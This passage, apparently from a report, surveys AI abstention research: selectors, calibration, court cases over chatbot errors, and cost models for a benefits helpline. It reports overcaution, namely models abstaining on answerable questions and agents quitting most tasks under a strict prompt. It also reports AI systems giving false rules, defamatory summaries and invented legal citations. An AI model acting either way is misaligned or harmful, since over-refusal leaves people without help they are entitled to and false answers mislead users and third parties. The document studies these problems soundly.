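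Telling Claude to assess the evidence first was more efficient than using the verifier on these problems, because it took one call instead of two and raised abstention without reducing accuracy. It still left at least 94 wrong answers, compared with about 78 for the verifier, so the verifier would score higher if the penalty for wrong answers were large enough. On documents, the severe warning did better, raising Claude's abstention from 17.0% to 71.2% while accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 64.6%. With the verifier, abstention reached 85.2%, but accuracy dropped to 46.2%.

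Extra rounds made the verifier less strict, and GPT-5 recovered some accuracy but abstained less often. The usual confidence estimators were weak on the figures. When Claude answered each problem ten times and abstained unless a majority of its answers agreed, it abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable problems.

### Missing and contradictory evidence

*Knowing When Not to Answer* also compared the alterations, using Claude alone with the severe warning and step-by-step reasoning.

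| Part | Alteration | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evidence removed | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question outside the document's scope | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 37.6% |
| Figures | Question rewritten to be impossible | 78.5% |
| Figures | Question made ambiguous | 45.8% |
| Figures | Figure blurred, darkened or obstructed | 43.3% |
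| Figures | Figure masked or cropped | 26.2% |

Models noticed missing evidence in documents much more easily than contradictory evidence. According to the paper, this is because a hidden page leaves an obvious gap, which a model can recognize before it tries to work out an answer. With a contradictory note, everything the model needs seems to be present, so it tries to reconcile the two accounts. The same idea would explain why masked figures were the hardest case, since the question still made sense and enough of the figure remained to prompt a guess.

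This explanation came after the results, and the study did not separately measure how obvious each gap was. The figure for contradictions should also be interpreted carefully because the note left the original evidence intact. Suppose a report's accounts give revenue of $40 million, and an unsigned note at the end gives $60 million. An assistant that replies "$40 million" and mentions the conflict has arguably done better than one that abstains. Some answers counted as failures in the benchmark may have been reasonable, although a reply that ignored the note would leave the user unaware of the conflict.

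### Checking where the model looked

A verifier has to judge whether the evidence supports an answer, which can be as hard as answering. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, make this easier by having the model show its evidence. The model can zoom in on parts of the image as it reasons, and it returns these crops with its answer. A selector with four billion parameters then reads the question, the image, the reasoning, the crops and the answer, and gives three scores:

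- correctness, for whether the answer is right;
- localization, for whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image;
- coherence, for whether the crops support the answer.

To train the localization score, the researchers used images with the relevant regions already marked. The label was positive if the crops covered, on average, at least 75% of these regions. Another model supplied the coherence labels, which matched human judgements in 92% of 200 cases. If the crops missed the relevant region, the coherence label was automatically negative.

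The final confidence is 0.6 times correctness plus 0.3 times localization plus 0.1 times coherence. An answer that scores 0.9 for correctness, 0.2 for localization and 0.1 for coherence gets 0.61, while one that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.84. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore withhold the first answer, which seemed more likely to be correct but had weaker evidence.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector only on answers from a small open model, Pixel-Reasoner, then used it unchanged on answers from o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. This works because the selector uses only a model's output, whereas the 2022 selector needed internal representations that companies don't usually provide. The table compares SIEVES with an otherwise identical selector trained only on correctness. Each cell gives coverage with that selector, then with SIEVES.

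| Test, with permitted risk | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, small details in photographs (5%) | 1.4% → 9.7% | 0.0% → 23.1% | 40.7% → 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k, very large images (1%) | 0.0% → 2.3% | 1.0% → 8.0% | 4.5% → 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, including tables and aerial views (5%) | 0.0% → 4.0% | 0.1% → 1.7% | 1.2% → 12.2% |
| VizWiz (20%) | 0.1% → 7.6% | 0.0% → 11.7% | 0.0% → 8.1% |
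| AdVQA, questions written to fool models (10%) | 0.2% → 2.8% | 3.8% → 8.2% | 32.5% → 33.3% |

SIEVES had higher coverage in all 15 cases, but the largest gain is partly due to a weak comparison. Gemini answered 94.3% of the V* Bench questions correctly, so it needed to withhold very few answers to reach 5% risk. An untrained model that judged whether each answer was correct achieved 93.5% coverage on that benchmark, almost as much as SIEVES.

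The results are most sobering on VizWiz, where o3 with SIEVES could answer fewer than 12% of the questions even if users accepted one wrong answer in five. Its accuracy was 46.9%, so by Kotte's formula for the minimum share of answers a system must withhold, a perfect selector could have answered about 59% at that error rate. Better recognition of errors would therefore help blind users a great deal, even without a more accurate model.

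An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the test questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested this for o3 by choosing thresholds on separate data, with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer. Averaged over the five tests, SIEVES scored 12.2 points per 100 questions and the simpler selector scored 6.6. On VizWiz, the scores were 6.3 and 1.9. Producing 100 answers cost an average of $1.85, and scoring them with the selector added less than one cent. Sampling five answers to each question and measuring their agreement cost $9.83.

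### Keeping the answers a model already gets right

Adding abstention to a model that people already use can withhold answers the model used to get right. Users then lose something they relied on, and overall accuracy can hide the loss. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, gives an example in which training a model to abstain lowered its accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points. The model lost 62 right answers and corrected 41 errors.

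Zhang proposes a method called ReFrain, which sets a limit on the right answers lost and then abstains on as many unanswerable questions as it can. It works on multiple-choice questions that include "none of the above":

1. A probe reads the scores the model gives to every token in its vocabulary just before it starts its answer, and estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. On a calibration set, the operator finds the highest threshold that keeps the loss of right answers within the limit.
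3. In use, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the probe's score is below the threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone.

The calibration set had 2,406 answerable questions, so a limit of 0.5% permitted at most 12 lost answers. Choosing the threshold requires only answerable questions, but training the probe also requires unanswerable ones. The system can veto an answer but can't rewrite it, so it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one or correct an error.

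A limit of zero also provides a guarantee. The calibration questions came from 183 groups of related images, and a new group can lose a right answer only if its lowest-scoring right answer scores below every right answer in those groups. If the new group is exchangeable with the others, the probability of this is at most 1/184, or about 0.5%. The guarantee doesn't cover a limit of 0.5% or images from a different source.

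For the experiments, Zhang first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, on 677 answerable questions. This corrected 57 of its errors on the test set, which had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones. In the unanswerable questions, the right option was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the image didn't fit the question. In the table, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA is a form of abstention training that also gives the model a signal of how well the image and text match.

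| Method | Correct on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Right answers lost | Errors corrected | Gains kept, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 87.2% | 54.6% | – | – | 57 |
| ReFrain, limit 0 | 87.2% | 61.9% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, limit 0.5% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 86.9% | 64.7% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 85.3% | 87.5% | 140 | 33 | 23 |
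| ReFrain's probe, default threshold | 81.9% | 92.2% | 298 | 0 | 45 |

ReFrain compares filters under the same limit on lost right answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues, a different group, tested TAPS at equal coverage. The cleanest comparison is with a classifier based on how well the image matches the text. At the 0.5% limit, both filters lost eight right answers on the test set, but ReFrain's probe abstained on 74.1% of the unanswerable questions and the classifier on 56.6%.

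The model given ordinary abstention training lost 140 right answers and abstained on 87.5% of unanswerable questions. It had no adjustable threshold, so it couldn't be set to the same limit as ReFrain. At a limit of 1%, ReFrain lost 70 right answers and abstained on 82.9% of unanswerable questions. If its threshold were loosened until it also lost 140, it would probably come close to 87.5%. The 70 lost answers were 1.24% of the total, so calibrating to a 1% limit doesn't ensure that the limit holds on new questions.

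Zhang then froze the models and thresholds and tested them on 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable questions about science diagrams. ReFrain lost no right answers at either limit. With the 0.5% limit, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 21.7% to 66.1%, compared with 33.3% for CLIP-UP EmbLoRA. Ordinary abstention training did slightly better, at 71.0%. It lost four right answers but corrected five wrong ones, so its lack of a strict limit did almost no harm on these questions.

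Whether a strict limit is worthwhile depends on the error penalty λ and on how many questions are unanswerable. Compared with the 0.5% limit, the probe's default threshold loses about 5 more right answers per 100 answerable questions but withholds about 18 more unsupported answers per 100 unanswerable ones. At λ = 1, the default threshold scores higher if more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. At λ = 9, it scores higher if more than about 3% are. The average score does not reflect which users lose right answers, so an operator may still prefer the stricter limit if the same users ask the same kinds of question every day and rely on the answers in their work.

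## What a risk-aware deployment requires

An operator choosing between a strict limit and a loose one needs to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does and who bears it. Court records are useful evidence on wrong answers, because someone had to show that harm occurred.

### Who has paid for wrong answers

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that reply gave the opposite rule. Moffatt spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on two flights, and the airline refused the discount. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable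 care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Abstention would probably have prevented the loss, since the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. But a confidence threshold might not have led the chatbot to abstain. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and a program can repeat an outdated rule consistently. Comparing the reply with the linked page would have been a better check, and it would have allowed the chatbot to answer correctly instead of abstaining.

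In the next case, the company harmed had not used the system. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a German publishing house and the word for "scam" saw AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, that linked the publisher to subscription traps and other firms' dubious practices. Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled in May that the overviews were Google's own statements, partly because they made connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. It issued an interim injunction against most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google planned to appeal and described the errors as specific and narrow (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*).

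Withholding these overviews would have prevented the harm, and users would have lost little, because they would still have had the ordinary search results. Checking whether samples agreed might not have caught the error, since searches on three dates over three weeks produced similar accusations. Comparing the overviews with the linked pages could have caught it, and the court found that Google was able to do so.

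Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided in Google's favour in a trademark case about AI answers that pointed to cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. *KI Flash* (SKW Schwarz, 2026) notes that these answers largely kept to the search results and linked every statement to one of them. The two courts applied different laws, but in both cases it mattered whether the text went beyond its sources. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are in line with Munich's, and concludes that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for its output. That conclusion is broad, given that the Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice and Google disputes the Munich ruling.

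Invented legal citations waste the time of courts and opponents, and can ruin a client's case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. It had reached 1,455 by mid-May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to the company Vaquill, so the database grew by about five decisions a day. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves. The database counts decisions rather than filings, so it omits invented citations that no court noticed.

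Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes one of the most costly cases. A New York lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, then filed more false citations after the court questioned the first ones. The judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

A tool that withheld any case it could not find in a database would probably have caught the 14 cases. Hicks describes a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records. Such a tool would also withhold real cases missing from the database and let through real cases cited for claims they do not support.

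### Payoffs for a benefits helpline

Suppose a government agency uses a language model to answer 100,000 questions a day about welfare benefits. A wrong answer may cause a claimant to miss a payment, or to receive too much and have to repay the excess. Their landlord may go unpaid, and staff have to correct the record. When the system abstains and defers to staff, the agency pays for their time and the claimant waits. Some claimants will give up on money they are entitled to.

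Because the stakes differ, the agency separates 80,000 routine questions, such as which form to use, from 20,000 questions about entitlement, such as whether a part-time job reduces a payment. It estimates the following losses relative to a correct answer:

| | Routine | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | $20 | $400 |
| Three minutes of staff time | $2 | $2 |
| Claimant's loss from waiting | $2 | $6 |
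| Threshold for answering | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With losses in this form, the threshold is 1 − (loss from deferring / loss from a wrong answer). The loss estimates can be rough. If a wrong entitlement answer costs $200 instead of $400, the threshold falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. But if many answers have scores in that range, this change can affect thousands of questions.

The agency's rules are in writing, so it should first check whether the relevant rule supports the answer. This check could have caught the errors at Air Canada and Google. It will not detect a misunderstanding of the claimant's circumstances, so the agency also needs a correctness score, such as one from a probe, calibrated separately for the two kinds of question.

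### Staff time as the limit

Suppose the questions fall into these groups after calibration. The last column shows what the agency and claimant together gain, on average, if staff answer a question instead of the system. For now, we assume that staff are always right.

| Question | Chance the system is right | Questions a day | Gain from deferring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | 50% | 1,500 | $192 |
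| Entitlement | 85% | 2,500 | $52 |
| Entitlement | 96% | 4,000 | $8 |
| Entitlement | 99% | 12,000 | −$4 |
| Routine | 60% | 4,000 | $4 |
| Routine | 85% | 6,000 | −$1 |
| Routine | 98% | 70,000 | −$3.60 |

Under the thresholds, staff would review 12,000 questions a day, which takes 600 hours at three minutes each. If the agency can defer only 10% of all questions, it has 500 hours of review time a day, or about 83 people reviewing for six hours each.

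It should then defer the questions with the largest gains first. That means all 8,000 entitlement questions below the threshold and 2,000 of the routine ones at 60%, for a gain of $458,000 a day. Deferring the 10,000 answers with the lowest confidence would gain only about $370,000, because staff would spend time on thousands of routine questions while the system answered the entitlement questions at 96% and many of those at 85%.

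This leaves 2,000 routine questions that the system would get wrong 40% of the time. It can abstain on these without deferring them, for example by linking to the page that lists the forms. Abstaining is better than answering if it costs the claimant less than $8 on average, which is the expected loss from a wrong answer.

### Mistakes and delays in review

Staff also make mistakes. Let E be the loss from a wrong answer, D the loss from deferring, p the chance that the system is right and h the share of deferred questions that staff get wrong. Answering loses (1 − p) × E on average and deferring loses D + h × E, so the system should answer when

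p ≥ 1 − h − D/E

If staff get 3% of questions wrong, the entitlement threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.95, so the 4,000 entitlement questions at 96% are no longer worth deferring. That leaves 8,000 deferred questions, which take 400 hours and fit within the limit.

Hurrying the reviewers would cost more than it saved. Cutting the time from three minutes to two on the 4,000 remaining entitlement questions would save about $2,700 a day. If the reviewers' error rate rose from 3% to 5% as a result, they would give 80 more wrong answers a day, costing $32,000.

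Delay depends on when the questions arrive. If 10,000 deferred questions arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, they keep 50 people fully busy. If 1,500 arrive in one hour instead of 1,000, the last of them waits half an hour, and the backlog lasts all day because the staff can only keep up with new questions. A longer wait raises D, so when the queue is long, the system should answer more routine questions itself and leave questions about entitlement to the staff.

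The court cases also show how people can fail to catch an error. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate discount, but there is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about applying after travel. A handover that included the chatbot's reply would have given the representative a chance to correct it. The New York lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal court in Mississippi issued an order containing a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people after a law clerk used an AI tool. An appeals court removed the judge from the case in October 2026.

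These cases became public because review failed, so they don't show how often it fails. The agency can measure its own review failure rate by mixing questions with known answers into the reviewers' queue.

### The price of too much caution

A cautious model can overwhelm the staff. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, tested 15 models from 2025 or before on questions about fictional companies and products, with documents to consult. For 54 questions, the documents contained the answer. Another 60 were unanswerable, mostly because the researchers had removed the relevant documents. Every model took the test in Japanese and in English. These are averages for the two languages:

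| Model | Abstained on answerable questions | Handled unanswerable questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of over-abstention and GPT-4.1 mini the lowest. These rates include any abstentions that replaced wrong answers, so they may overstate the problem. Llama's results show that a model can abstain too often and still answer many questions it should not.

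Suppose the helpline had to choose between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and a tenth of its questions were unanswerable. For every 1,000 questions, Claude would give about four fewer unsupported answers but abstain on about 175 more answerable questions. Leaving aside wrong answers to answerable questions, this trade-off is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer is at least 42 times as harmful as an unnecessary abstention. The agency estimates that ratio at 50 for entitlement questions and 5 for routine ones, so Claude would suit only entitlement questions. Using it for everything would add about 17,500 deferrals a day, far more than the staff could handle.

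The rates are rough because there were so few test questions, but some of the differences are large. Claude abstained on eight of the answerable questions in Japanese and on 20 in English, although the English questions were translations of the Japanese ones. An agency that serves people in several languages should therefore measure over-abstention in each. Over-abstention can also result from how documents are prepared. When the researchers split large tables into pieces and shuffled them, models often abstained even though the evidence was there. Preparing the documents better would reduce such abstentions without increasing the risk of unsupported answers.

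A claimant who gets no answer may ask a less careful chatbot. Suppose one in five does, and the chatbot gets 30% of entitlement questions wrong. Each abstention then adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × $400 = $24. This lowers the entitlement threshold from 0.98 to 0.92, even before allowing for mistakes by staff. The agency can check the one-in-five figure by asking a sample of claimants who got no answer what they did next.

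Evidence from legal work suggests that well-known errors do little to drive users away. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, despite three years of publicity about fake citations. People representing themselves often use the same tools because they can't get a lawyer, so an answer of "ask a lawyer" may not help them. The survey figures fit Xing's view that companies have little commercial reason to make models abstain more, but they measure how many people use AI, not how they react when it abstains.

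### After an abstention

When a partial answer or a clarifying question does not resolve the claimant's question, the system should pass the conversation to staff and tell the claimant how long the wait is likely to be. The agency should also record the date of the question so that the claimant does not miss a deadline while waiting for a reply.

To monitor errors, the agency grades a random sample of the answers its system gives. Satisfaction ratings cannot replace this grading, because the blind and low-vision people in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study could not mark down errors they had not noticed. To monitor over-abstention, the agency can save each answer the system withholds and compare it with the staff's answer. Staff should answer before they see the saved answer, because they might otherwise accept it without checking.

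Most of the withheld answers will be correct even if the thresholds are right. Of the 8,000 deferrals in the example, the system would have answered 5,275 correctly and 2,725 wrongly. A high share of correct answers among those withheld is therefore a fault only when it exceeds the accuracy the threshold requires.

The system would still give about 280 wrong answers a day to entitlement questions, so claimants need a quick way to report them. The publisher in the Munich case complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google said it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publisher to an online form. On 24 February, it asked for more information. The court found that even after the complaints, Google had not checked the overview against its sources. When the benefits agency confirms an error, it should search its records for other claimants who received the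 same answer.

### Agents and irreversible actions

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending money or editing files. If the helpline gives a claimant the wrong rule, staff may be able to correct it the next day, but if it changes the claimant's bank details by mistake, the next payment may go to a stranger before anyone notices. Some actions, such as sending Bitcoin to the wrong address, may be impossible to undo. Monitoring afterwards can't prevent such losses, so the agent has to decide before it acts whether to abstain.

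Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether a prompt could make agents stop in time. They gave 12 models 144 tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to give a delivery person access to a smart lock without making clear which person. Another language model simulated the tools, and a model also scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

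One version of the prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. This raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. A stricter version told it to quit if it needed more information to act safely or could not rule out negative consequences. This raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These are some of the results for the stricter version, with scores before and after:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
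|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |

The loss of helpfulness varied between models, which the average does not show. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Most of the open models rarely quit, so they lost little helpfulness and gained little safety.

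Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, probably because it had not been completing many of them properly. But the researchers had chosen tasks that were likely to go wrong. In ordinary use, most requests are safe, and an agent told to quit whenever it can't rule out negative consequences might abandon many of them. An operator should test such a prompt on routine tasks before relying on it. All 12 models tested are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

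Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, sets explicit payoffs for a coding agent that stores fixes for past bugs. Two faults can produce almost the same error messages but need different repairs, such as a locked database and one whose structure is out of date. A wrong repair can then send the agent down a false path. By default, a verified fix earns 2 points, using a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0.5 if the stored fix was unsuitable. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the agent should use a fix with probability p of being right when

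2p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 0.5(1 − p)

which gives a threshold of about 0.69. This may be reasonable for a change that a programmer can reverse, but it is too low for deleting a live database. In a small replay of recorded cases, Iscan's method used no wrong fixes and succeeded 62.5% of the time. The test did not involve a live agent, so it can't show how much damage the method would prevent in practice.

An operator can sort actions by how hard they are to undo instead of applying a single threshold to all of them. The benefits agent could look up a payment without asking, draft a change of bank details for the claimant to confirm, and leave cancelling a claim to staff.

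### Who sets the threshold

Developers know the most about how a model behaves and decide whether it can abstain, but they usually don't know how much harm a wrong answer would do in a particular service. Operators can estimate that harm and test the model on their own questions, but they have an incentive to count their own losses and overlook everyone else's. Users know how a wrong answer would affect them, but they rarely know how often the system is wrong.

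Companies have tried in court to shift the burden of checking to users. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website, and Google argued that people know they should check AI-generated information. Both arguments failed. The Munich court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Lawyers, however, have a professional duty to verify what they file. Vetrugno places the responsibility on company boards, which he thinks need control over the system but don't have to understand every output.

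These responsibilities can be combined. A developer can supply a model that abstains and gives usable confidence scores, and the operator can set a minimum threshold for each use. Users could then raise that threshold, but letting them lower it is defensible only when they alone would bear the loss. The German publisher had no say in how cautious Google's overviews were, so a searcher's willingness to accept risk could not justify the harm to the publisher.

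The rulings set no threshold and do not require a system to say "I don't know". In British Columbia, the tribunal required reasonable care to make statements accurate and not misleading. An operator with a tested threshold and records of its error rates would have evidence of such care. The German claim for an injunction does not depend on fault, so a good filter would be no defence once a false statement had appeared. The Munich court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained. It also found that the EU's AI Act did not govern the dispute, since the Act only adds a right to complain to a regulator to the legal remedies injured parties already have.

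Developers' rules address uncertainty more directly. OpenAI's post on why language models hallucinate cites the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. These rules favour expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification over giving confident information that may be wrong. The Model Spec is company policy rather than law, and operators must decide how much uncertainty is too much. The benefits agency could follow it and still have to compensate a claimant who relied on a wrong answer.
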